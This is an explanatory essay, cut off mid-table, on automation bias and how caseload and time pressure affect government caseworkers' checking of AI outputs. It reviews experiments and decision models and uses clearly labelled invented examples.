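# Cognitive load and automation bias: do high caseloads and time pressure worsen over-reliance on AI in government work?

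## What automation bias is, and how workload could affect it in casework

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated output in place of one's own checking, so that errors in the output pass into the decision. Psychologists first described it in the 1990s, in studies of cockpit automation. It matters to governments now because benefits offices, asylum units and enforcement agencies increasingly give caseworkers AI-generated scores, recommendations, summaries, drafts or answers to questions. Many of these caseworkers have a long queue and little time for each file. Whether these conditions make them more likely to accept wrong outputs is an empirical question that is harder to test than it looks.

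A social worker in Britain used an AI transcription tool to summarise a conversation with a client, and the summary indicated suicidal ideation, though the client had said nothing of the kind. The social worker noticed the error and later described it to researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as Social Work Today reported. The institute interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils, according to *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026). CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on adult social care law, noted in its commentary on the study that some staff spend an hour checking the AI output, while others, badly short of time, spend a few minutes on it and paste it into the file.

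Suppose a colleague with a dozen visits still to write up gets the same summary and pastes it in. The file now records a suicide risk that does not exist, and the next person to open it will plan around that risk. The colleague has made a commission error, which means acting on an AI output that is wrong. If the client had talked about suicide and the tool had left it out, a social worker who accepted the summary would have made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. Omission errors are probably harder to catch in casework, because nothing on the screen shows that something is missing. The remedy for both errors is to check the AI output against the recording or notes it should be based on, which the research literature calls verification. Asylum caseworkers face much the same problem with the interview summaries that the UK Home Office has piloted.

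### The cockpit studies

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA on flight automation, coined the term "automation bias" in 1996, according to Goddard's doctoral thesis on computer advice in medicine. In a study of pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for the omission and commission errors that people make when an automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement", or rule-of-thumb substitute, for looking out for information and thinking it through. On this account, the pilot relies on the computer's alert instead of reading the instruments.

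The cleanest early demonstration of automation bias is in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and reported their position at points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. This group knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

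On the six silent events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On the six wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 even though they could see the correct reading, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against about 84. The aid improved average performance but also introduced a new kind of error, which an agency could miss if it judges a tool by its average.

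Professionals seem to be susceptible too. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots in one simulator test shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to office work. A gauge takes a second to read and Skitka's gauges were never wrong, whereas a caseworker may need twenty minutes with a file that contradicts itself. Caseworkers therefore have a stronger motive to skip the check, but also more reason to expect problems.

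### Caseload, time pressure and load

People often use "workload" for several things that can vary independently. Caseload is the number of cases a worker must handle in a given period. Time pressure means having less time for a decision than the worker would otherwise take. Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited attention and working memory in use, and the load a task imposes can differ from the load the worker feels.

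A higher caseload can quickly create time pressure. A caseworker with 30 hours a week for files has 30 minutes for each at 60 files a week, but only 20 minutes at 90. If reading the file and writing the decision take 18 minutes regardless, this 50% rise in caseload cuts the time left for checking the AI output from 12 minutes to 2. Checking time doesn't have to shrink, though, because managers may let the backlog grow, or the caseworker may stay late or write shorter letters. Time pressure can also arise without any change in caseload, from a legal deadline or a time limit set in an experiment.

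The load that a task imposes depends on how many documents, rules and interruptions the worker has to keep in mind. The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* raised this load with more complex prescribing tasks and interruptions. The load people report feeling may not match the load imposed on them. Skitka's students rated the simulator as equally difficult, and their own effort as equally great, with and without the aid, even though the aid announced most of the events for them. A survey in which caseworkers report feeling overloaded is therefore weak evidence of how much time they have or how demanding their files are.

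*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review of 74 studies selected from 13,821 papers, lists workload, task complexity and time constraint as separate influences on automation bias. The distinction matters in practice because experiments tend to vary time pressure, while offices tend to vary workload. An experimenter can put a countdown on the screen for an hour, but a benefits office might add thirty cases a week for a year, and its staff would adapt to that in ways a one-hour session can't reproduce.

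High caseloads may leave workers less time per case, so that they check the AI's advice less and accept more of its errors. One reason to expect this is that the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey trace automation bias to where people direct their attention. But any of these links could fail, including the one between checking and catching errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people in some experiments followed wrong automated advice even after they had opened enough information to see that it was wrong. More time might not have helped them much.

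### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Reliance is how far a person's decisions follow the AI output, whether the output is right or wrong. An override is a decision that departs from the output. There are four possible outcomes, since the output can be right or wrong and the caseworker can follow or override it.

| | Caseworker follows the output | Caseworker overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
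| **Output is right** | Justified reliance | Under-reliance: a good output rejected |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error passes | The caseworker catches the error |

(Catching an error does not guarantee a correct decision. A caseworker can reject a wrong output and replace it with a different mistake.)

In an invented example, a northern and a southern office each handle 1,000 cases with an AI tool that is wrong in 50 of them. Caseworkers in the north accept 940 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones. Those in the south accept 910 correct outputs and all 50 wrong ones. Both managers see an acceptance rate of 96%, but the northern caseworkers caught 30 of the 50 errors, while the southern ones caught none and overrode only correct outputs.

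When staff accept more of a tool's outputs during a busy month, they may be accepting more errors, or they may be making fewer needless overrides. If the tool is usually more accurate than a person in a hurry, it is sensible to rely on it more under time pressure. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong. Ordinary logs of acceptances and overrides do not show this, so most of what researchers know comes from experiments in which they planted the errors themselves.

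### Measuring over-reliance

The simplest measure of automation bias is the number of wrong outputs a person follows divided by the number they see. Skitka's students followed their six wrong instructions 65% of the time. This measure can overstate automation bias because people also make mistakes unaided, sometimes the same ones as the machine.

Goddard's thesis pools four medical experiments that compared clinicians who got wrong computer advice with clinicians who got none. Three tested the reading of electrocardiograms, and one tested nurses checking drug orders. Clinicians got 231 of 427 decisions wrong (54%) with wrong advice and 172 of 407 wrong (42%) without advice. The wrong advice therefore added about 12 errors per hundred decisions, but someone who looked only at the advised group would have attributed all 54 errors per hundred to the advice. The pooled risk ratio is 1.26 (95%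 confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), which is the source of the often-repeated finding that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

That estimate is now out of date. It rests on four small experiments, the latest from 2009, that used text advice from older clinical software. It also doesn't show the effect of workload, because the experiments compared advice with no advice.

Researchers can also separate errors caused by the machine's advice from the person's own by having people record a judgment before they see the AI output (a decide-first order). They then count the correct first judgments that people change to wrong ones after wrong advice. Medical researchers call these reversals negative consultations, and Goddard considers them the clearest measure of automation bias. They occurred in 6% to 11% of cases across four studies. In one of these studies, the advice led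 clinicians to change a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% of cases and a wrong answer to a correct one in 12%, so it made them more accurate overall.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate, about 7%, among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI.

These percentages look small partly because researchers divide by all cases, including those in which no reversal could have happened. Suppose an AI tool is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, the caseworker's first judgment is correct in 8 of those 10, and the caseworker then switches to the AI's wrong answer in 6 of those 8. The reversal rate is 6% of all cases, but 75% of the cases in which a reversal could have happened. A two-week gap adds another problem, because an expert who looks at the same image twice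 may change an estimate for reasons unrelated to the AI.

For judgments that take the form of a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

Say a benefits officer first puts an overpayment at £400, the AI output gives £1,000, and the officer settles on £700. The weight is (700 − 400) ÷ (1,000 − 400), or 0.5, because the officer has moved halfway towards the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means no movement and a weight of 1 means full adoption. The weight is negative when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. It is undefined when the advice equals the initial judgment. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which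 the mean weight was about 0.54.

The weight of advice measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether relying on it was a mistake. The officer's move from £400 to £700 cut the error from £500 to £200 if the true overpayment was £900, but raised it from £50 to £250 if the true overpayment was £450. An experiment can therefore show that people under pressure give the AI more weight without showing that they accept more of its errors.

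### The evidence in 2026, and the comparison it needs

More recently, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. They define it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This differs slightly from Mosier and Skitka's emphasis on failing to look for other information. The difference matters for workload because a shortage of time more obviously explains why people would not look than why they would look and then dismiss what they find.

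In the experiment they single out, 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable views of AI. The effort result is the closest their account comes to a finding about workload, but the effort needed to make a correction is not the same as time pressure or a high caseload. They also note that researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice, and that long-term studies are scarce.

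The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have rated the images without suggestions.

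To test whether workload worsens automation bias, a study has to measure whether load raises the share of wrong AI outputs that people accept, and whether that increase exceeds the extra mistakes the same people would make in a hurry without the AI. This requires four conditions: working alone with enough time, alone under time pressure, with AI and enough time, and with AI under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues tested all 28 of their pathologists in all four conditions, which is much of the reason their small study deserves attention.

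A hypothetical example shows why it matters to test caseworkers without the AI as well. Suppose that caseworkers with ample time get 20% of a set of difficult cases wrong alone, and 40% wrong when an AI output misleads them. Under time pressure, they get 35% wrong alone and 50% wrong with the misleading output. Time pressure raises the error rate with the AI from 40% to 50%, but the errors added by the AI fall from 20 points to 15, because the hurried caseworkers were already making many of these mistakes. Only the 50% matters to the applicant, but an agency choosing a remedy needs the other figures too. Withdrawing the tool would reduce errors on these cases to 35%, while restoring the time would reduce them only to 40%. However, withdrawing the tool would also lose its benefit in every case where the output was right and the hurried caseworker would have been wrong alone.

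## Why people check less when time and attention are short

Caseworkers who are short of time could write shorter letters or let the phone ring, so time pressure alone doesn't explain why they would skip checking the AI output instead. One difference is that nobody sees when a check is missing. An unanswered phone keeps ringing and a missing letter brings a complaint, but a decision based on an unchecked output looks the same in the file as any other.

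Researchers disagree about why busy people check less. Some psychologists think that attention drifts away from a system that usually works, whether or not the person means it to. Some computer scientists think that people choose whether to check by weighing the time and effort against the benefit. Three management scholars have also shown mathematically that an accurate machine can make a busy person think harder. The disagreement matters in practice because a quicker way to check should help someone who is choosing to skip the check, but may do little for someone who hasn't noticed skipping it.

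### Attention and trust

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. They concluded that the two problems, which psychologists had mostly treated separately, overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

In their explanation, neglecting the machine makes further neglect more likely. A person has some tasks to do by hand and one that the machine does. The manual tasks stop if the person stops, while the automated task carries on, so the manual tasks get more of the person's attention. How much attention the automated task loses depends partly on trust, because someone who thinks the machine is reliable will give monitoring it a low priority. The machine is right most of the time, so neglecting it usually has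 no visible consequence, and a long spell without failure makes the low priority seem justified. Noticing a failure raises that priority, but a person who has stopped looking notices fewer failures.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this loop could be in casework. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a caseworker handles 60 files a week. If the caseworker checks every file and catches every error, they find about three errors a week. If they cut back to checking one file in ten, they find about one error every three weeks, even though the tool is no more accurate than before.

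According to the review, complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias also affects both groups, whether people work alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. That last claim is sweeping, and it can only cover the kinds of training that researchers had tried by 2010. Still, it should worry an agency whose main safeguard is guidance telling staff to check.

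On this account, workload impairs monitoring more through competing tasks than through lack of time. A visa officer who has an hour for one file but is interrupted by phone calls and a colleague's questions may monitor the AI output worse than an officer who has ten minutes and no interruptions. The account also helps explain why some people in earlier experiments followed the automated advice even after opening the information that contradicted it. They may have looked at the screen while thinking about something else.

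The account is hard to prove wrong, which is a weakness. Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency and bias to an interaction of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics, which covers nearly everything that could vary in an experiment. If a heavier load fails to increase over-reliance, a defender can say the participants distrusted the tool or hadn't used it for long enough. The account predicts the direction of each factor's effect but not its size.

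### Checking as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Each option has demands, such as time and mental effort, and benefits, such as pay or professional pride, and people tend to choose the one that looks best on balance. More people should therefore choose an option when it becomes less demanding or more rewarding.

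Many researchers had expected people to catch more errors when an AI explained its answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues developed their account to explain why, in several experiments, the explanations made no difference or made over-reliance worse. They suggest that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. In one experiment, participants answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation was about as much work as reading the passage. A benefits officer would face the same problem with a two-page AI rationale for a three-page application.

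To test the idea, they ran five studies in which 731 online participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies, so participants had no general reason to prefer its judgment to their own. The mazes came in three sizes, from a 10-by-10 grid to a 50-by-50 grid. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

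Participants who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the hardest ones, where tracing the route was far less work than solving the maze. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was harder to follow. Participants with the list accepted more wrong answers than those with the highlighted route, and about as many as those with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error obvious. The 15 participants who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

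The results on difficulty could also reflect a limit of ability rather than a choice to save effort, since someone may try hard to solve a large maze, fail, and fall back on the AI's answer. The study of bonuses is better evidence of choice. Its 114 participants each did the hardest mazes at two bonus rates, 1 cent and 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. A bigger bonus doesn't make a maze easier, so participants must have been holding back some effort at the lower rate.

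To measure how much people valued explanations, the researchers also gave 76 participants repeated choices between earning 100 credits with the AI's answer alone and earning fewer credits with an added explanation. On the medium mazes, participants gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted route than for the written directions. This difference was worth slightly under two cents, which is tiny but in the direction the account predicts.

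None of the five studies varied time pressure, so the link to workload is an inference. If a queue makes each minute more valuable, people should spend less time checking. This is plausible, but moving from mazes to casework is a large step. A wrong route through a maze visibly crosses a wall, whereas a case summary that leaves out a doctor's letter looks complete. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far their results extend to high-stakes decisions, tasks with no clear right answer or imperfect explanations, and much of an asylum caseworker's work involves these conditions.

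In *Trusting the Tool*, a study of language models that audit computer code, Liu and Gao (2026) draw on this line of research to note that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the output is easy compared with solving the task alone. Before buying a tool, an agency could test whether this condition holds by timing its staff as they verify the tool's output and as they do the same task without it.

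Vasconcelos and colleagues disagree with Parasuraman and Manzey less than it first appears. They say that people weigh costs and benefits subconsciously, so a caseworker could make the "choice" without being aware of it. Both accounts can also explain why telling people to check does so little, since an instruction doesn't remove the competing tasks or make the check quicker.

### How an accurate machine can add to mental effort

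Rational inattention is an economic theory in which people choose how much information to take in before making a decision. More information improves the decision but takes mental effort, so a person may study a file closely, glance at it or decide without looking. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses this theory to model a person who receives a machine's input. In the model, the input is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and taking it in requires no effort.

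They proved that such input always makes decisions more accurate overall, though it can increase particular kinds of error, such as false positives. It can also increase mental effort when people are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking, even though those are the people a tool might be expected to relieve.

An invented example based on the standard form of the theory shows how it can happen. A benefit has a residence condition and a medical condition, and applicants must meet both. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 meet the residence condition and half of those also meet the medical one, so 200 qualify. A correct decision is worth one point to the caseworker, and attention has a price, c, for each unit of uncertainty that it removes (measured as entropy, in natural logarithms). The caseworker then examines a file only if the chance that the applicant qualifies lies between

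1 ÷ (1 + e^(1/c)) and 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1/c)).

Outside this range, the caseworker is already confident enough to decide without looking.

Each applicant has a 20% chance of qualifying. With plenty of time, c might be 0.2, and the range runs from 0.7% to 99.3%. Because 20% is inside that range, the caseworker examines every file. Under heavy load, c might be 1, and the range shrinks to between 27% and 73%. Because 20% is now below the range, the caseworker refuses every applicant without reading the files.

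Now suppose an AI tool shows with certainty who meets the residence condition. The caseworker can refuse 600 applicants immediately. The other 400 now have a 50% chance of qualifying, which is uncertain enough to give even the hurried caseworker a reason to open their files. That caseworker would have refused them without checking if the tool were not there, so the tool raises the caseworker's effort from zero. For the caseworker with plenty of time, the same tool cuts total effort by about 43%, mainly because 600 files no longer need examining.

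The example also reproduces the result about errors. Without the tool, the hurried caseworker wrongly refuses 200 people and wrongly approves nobody. With it, the caseworker makes about 54 errors of each kind, so total errors fall from 200 to about 108. But the wrongful approvals are new, so an auditor who looked only at overpayments would conclude that the tool had made things worse.

This result is evidence against the assumption that people under pressure always respond to a machine by thinking less. It doesn't show that busy people check AI outputs more carefully. The machine in the model is never wrong in what it reports, so over-reliance can't occur, and the extra effort goes into the parts of the file that the machine did not cover. The result also matters for agencies that buy AI to save time. ESMT Berlin, the business school where Boyacı and de Véricourt work, warned when it announced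 the research that adding a machine can make decisions take longer.

In a companion to another paper, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Beyond the Black Box*, allow the machine to be of high or low quality, with an explanation as a clue to which it is. A positive prediction from a high-quality machine is certain to be right, while one from a low-quality machine carries no information. If μ is the person's belief before the prediction and θ is the probability that the machine is of high quality, given the prediction and the explanation, the new belief is

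μ(1 − θ) + θ.

In the benefits example, suppose the tool assesses the whole claim instead of only the residence condition. An applicant starts with a 20% chance of qualifying, the tool recommends approval, and the caseworker is 80% confident in the tool. The chance of qualifying rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8, or 84%. This is above the hurried caseworker's limit of 73%, so that caseworker approves the claim unread, while the caseworker with more time still examines it. Even if the 80% confidence is justified, 16% of the claims the hurried caseworker approves unread will be wrong, so pressure can lead to over-reliance even when caseworkers don't trust the tool too much.

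### How long is a check worth?

None of these accounts gives a figure for how quickly accepted errors rise as a backlog grows. The simple model below illustrates what that relationship might look like. It uses invented numbers and does not come from a published study.

A reviewer spends m minutes checking each AI output. If the output is wrong, the check catches the error with probability 1 − e^(−km), where k measures how easy errors are to find. With k = 0.3, one minute of checking catches 26% of errors, three minutes catch 59% and ten minutes catch 95%, so each extra minute finds less than the one before. The AI is wrong with probability q, and each missed error costs the reviewer L. A minute of the reviewer's time is worth λ, which rises with the backlog because more cases are waiting for that minute. The expected cost of each case to the reviewer is

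λm + qL·e^(−km).

The reviewer should keep checking until another minute would cost more than it is likely to save. That point comes at

m = ln(qLk/λ) ÷ k,

or at zero if this figure is negative. If q = 0.10 and L = 100, the best checking time is about 3.7 minutes when λ = 1, and the reviewer accepts 33 errors per 1,000 cases. When a minute becomes twice as valuable, checking falls by more than half and accepted errors double. When it becomes three times as valuable, checking stops.

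| AI error rate (q) | Value of a minute (λ) | Minutes of checking | Share of wrong outputs accepted | Errors accepted per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.7 | 33% | 33 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.4 | 67% | 67 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 20% | 1 | 6.0 | 17% | 33 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.4 | 67% | 33 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 100% | 20 |

In the last three rows, the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 10% to 5%, but the reviewer accepts 33 errors per 1,000 cases each time. A more accurate AI gives the reviewer less reason to check, and the reduction in checking exactly cancels the improvement in the AI. As long as some checking continues, the number of accepted errors per case is λ/(Lk), which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, q. The office still saves time, about 38 hours per 1,000 cases when the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. But applicants see no fewer errors until the error rate falls below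 about 3.3%, the point in this example where the reviewer stops checking altogether. Below that, any further drop in the AI's error rate reduces accepted errors by the same amount.

With the same improvement in the tool, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, the usual measure of automation bias, doubles from 33% to 67%. A researcher comparing the two tools would find much more over-reliance on the better one, even though the same number of errors got through.

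If a better display makes checking easier and doubles k to 0.6, accepted errors halve to about 17 per 1,000 at λ = 1. At λ = 2 they return to 33, so the better display offsets a doubling in the value of time. Raising L also reduces errors, but L includes only the reviewer's loss from a missed error. If the applicant's loss is ten times as large, a check that took it into account would last about 11 minutes and let through 3 errors per 1,000. Stopping after 3.7 minutes is sensible given the reviewer's incentives, but it lets through more errors that harm applicants.

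The cancellation is exact only if the reviewer knows q, which people may misjudge. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes the figure is 5%. At λ = 1, the reviewer checks for 1.4 minutes instead of 3.7 and accepts 67 errors per 1,000, as many as if the value of time had doubled. Parasuraman and Manzey's loop would contribute to this misjudgment, because a long spell without visible failures would lower the reviewer's estimate of q even if q itself stayed the same.

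Checking the file can't catch some errors, such as an income figure that the applicant's employer reported incorrectly. If 30% of the AI's errors are of this kind, a reviewer who knows this will also check for less time, about 2.5 minutes at λ = 1, and will accept 63 errors per 1,000 instead of 33.

The model assumes that the first minute of checking is the most productive. This suits a short summary but not a thick file. If the reviewer has to spend four minutes opening and reading documents before they can find any error, checking is no longer worthwhile even at λ = 1, and accepted errors jump from 33 to 100 per 1,000. In offices with long files, reviewers might therefore stop checking abruptly as the queue grows.

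The model also leaves out fatigue and habit. Fatigue would mean a lower k late in the day, because a tired reviewer finds less in each minute. Habit is harder to add. In the model, the reviewer returns to 3.7 minutes as soon as the backlog clears, but a real caseworker who has spent six months accepting outputs unread might keep doing so.

### What each account predicts

The accounts often lead to the same prediction, that pressure makes over-reliance worse, so an experiment with that result doesn't show which account is right. Their predictions differ more about what kind of pressure matters and what happens when the pressure ends.

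| Change in the experiment | Attention account | Cost-benefit account | Rational inattention model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time, no other task | Little effect | Less checking, more errors accepted | Less examination of cases that already look clear |
| A second task, no time limit | Less monitoring, more errors accepted | An effect only if the second task makes checking more costly | Same as for less time, because attention is scarcer |
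| A long run of correct outputs | More errors accepted later | More errors accepted if people now expect fewer | No prediction when the machine is always accurate |
| A larger reward for correct decisions | No clear prediction | More checking, fewer errors accepted | More effort |
| The pressure ends | Checking recovers slowly, as people notice errors | Checking recovers at once | Effort returns to its earlier level at once |

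Records of what participants opened, and for how long, would help to separate the attention account from the cost-benefit account. If people are choosing to save effort, most of those who accept wrong outputs should not have opened the evidence. If their attention is elsewhere, some will open the evidence, spend a normal amount of time on it and still miss that it contradicts the output. The experiments on electronic prescribing are relevant because they varied task complexity and interruptions instead of the time allowed.

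If the cost-benefit account is right, an experiment can miss a real effect of pressure. In the checking-time model, accepted errors rise from 33 to 100 per 1,000 as λ goes from 1 to 3, then stay at 100 however much pressure increases. Participants who barely check even with plenty of time, perhaps because they may have nothing at stake, can't check much less under pressure. A time limit can also be too loose to have an effect. A five-minute limit makes no difference to someone who would have stopped after 3.7 minutes, whereas a two-minute limit raises accepted errors to about 55 per 1,000. Experimenters therefore need to know how long people take without a limit.

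Testing the rational inattention model requires a different comparison, between hurried people who have the AI and hurried people who work alone. The model predicts that people with an accurate AI will be more accurate overall and may put in more effort, especially on cases that people working alone would have dismissed at a glance. Experiments that give everyone the AI can't test this, even if they measure the effect of time pressure precisely.

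## Experiments on time pressure

Time pressure is easy to study because researchers can create it with an on-screen countdown. In experiments, participants have searched luggage X-rays for guns, compared faces, estimated tumour cells and solved logic puzzles, all with an automated aid. In several of these experiments, people followed the aid more when they had less time, but there is much less evidence that they also accepted more of its errors. One experiment with logic puzzles clearly found that they did. Two later experiments were inconclusive, partly because there were so few accepted errors to compare.

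### Can time pressure improve results?

Rice and Keller argued in 2009 that time pressure can improve performance when people use a highly reliable aid. In their study, people searched for targets with the aid's help. People with enough time tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and they matched or beat the aid, according to the summary in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013). In that follow-up study, time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find.

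The benefit also depends on how reliable the aid is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied the time allowed and the reliability of the aid in a simulated drone search for targets. Participants with less time depended more on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a person follows the aid without checking in a share r of cases and decides the rest alone. If the aid is right with probability a and the person with probability p, overall accuracy is

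r·a + (1 − r)·p.

Following the aid more often raises accuracy whenever the aid is right more often than the person. In a hypothetical example, the aid is right 95% of the time, and the person's own judgement is right 80% of the time with enough time and 65% in a hurry. If time pressure raises the share of cases in which the person follows the aid from 50% to 90%, overall accuracy rises from 87.5% to 92%. If the aid is right only 70% of the time, the same time pressure lowers overall accuracy from 75% to 69.5%.

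Even with the good aid, the aid's errors that the person accepts rise from 2.5% to 4.5% of all cases, while the person's own mistakes fall from 10% to 3.5%. Rice and Keller's result is therefore compatible with worse automation bias. A benefits office's total error rate could fall in a busy quarter even as staff accepted nearly twice as many of their tool's errors, and those errors might keep affecting the same kind of claimant.

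People can also use a tool more without deferring to it more. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, 2009) found that people doing a military planning task made significantly more calls to the automation under time pressure, but didn't significantly change how they solved the problem.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) did not find the gain that Rice and Keller had reported. For *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, they asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had 5 seconds for each image and the other had 10. Everyone did half of the task alone and half with an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 90.4% in the 10-second group and 83.7% in the 5-second group. The aid made people slightly less accurate overall (86.3%, against 88.3% without it), and the researchers found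 no evidence that people depended on it more when they had less time.

The experiment could measure how much people checked, because participants saw only a small window of the image at a time and had to move the window with the mouse. The software recorded how much of each bag they uncovered. When a bag contained no weapon, people with the aid stopped sooner and uncovered less of it than people without the aid. The aid reduced checking by about as much in the slower group as in the faster one.

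Time pressure mainly made people miss more weapons. The share of weapons missed was 9.4 percentage points higher in the faster group, while the share of harmless bags wrongly flagged was 4 points higher. With the 10-second limit, correct answers took about 3 seconds when there was a weapon and about 6.5 seconds when there was none, since a person can stop on finding a weapon but has to search the whole bag to rule one out. A shorter limit therefore cuts into these full searches first. Similarly, a caseworker may have to read an entire file to confirm that an AI summary has left nothing out.

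Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports a more favourable result from a different task, in which people searched for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure worsened their performance when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less when they were under pressure and also when they had the aid, and people using the aid always did worse than the aid alone.

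Two other luggage-screening experiments, with limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds, suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on when people see the aid's advice. In the first, people saw the advice before they inspected the image, and time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid. In the second, they saw the advice after inspecting the image, and pressure harmed only the people who had no aid. Pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment.

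### Whichever answer comes first

Two studies of newer AI tools seem to contradict each other about whether more time weakens the AI's influence. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues gave people an AI prediction at the start of the task, and people with more time moved further away from predictions that were wrong. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Cao, Gomez and Huang had people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and people with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI.

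*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, reconciles the two through anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they consider. Moving away from that answer takes time and effort, so people in a hurry stay closer to it, whether it came from the AI or was their own.

Cao and colleagues gave people problems in spatial reasoning and in estimating counts. They separately limited the time people had to study a problem before answering and the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion. The effect of the first limit depended on the task, but people followed the AI less when they had less time to weigh its suggestion. Cao and colleagues were measuring reliance, so this result could mean that people accepted fewer of the AI's errors, rejected more of its good advice, or both.

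In casework, anchoring would be most dangerous when a draft decision is already on the screen as the caseworker opens the file. Recording a view first would better protect caseworkers from a bad draft, but when hurried they would also be slower to give up a wrong view of their own. A face-comparison experiment without time pressure shows both the benefit and the drawback of answering first. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted the answer they had already given. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

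In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested both orders with and without time pressure. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. Applying rules to facts for about a minute is closer to a benefits decision than looking for a gun in a bag is. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of the puzzles, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, which gave it an accuracy of 70% when second-best answers counted for half a point. The study measured over-reliance directly, as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that participants gave as their own answer.

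In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. The timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out, but people could continue. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The design was flawed because people who had worked with the timer kept working in much the same way without it.

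The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, who each worked for 20 minutes either with the timer or without it.

| | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 |
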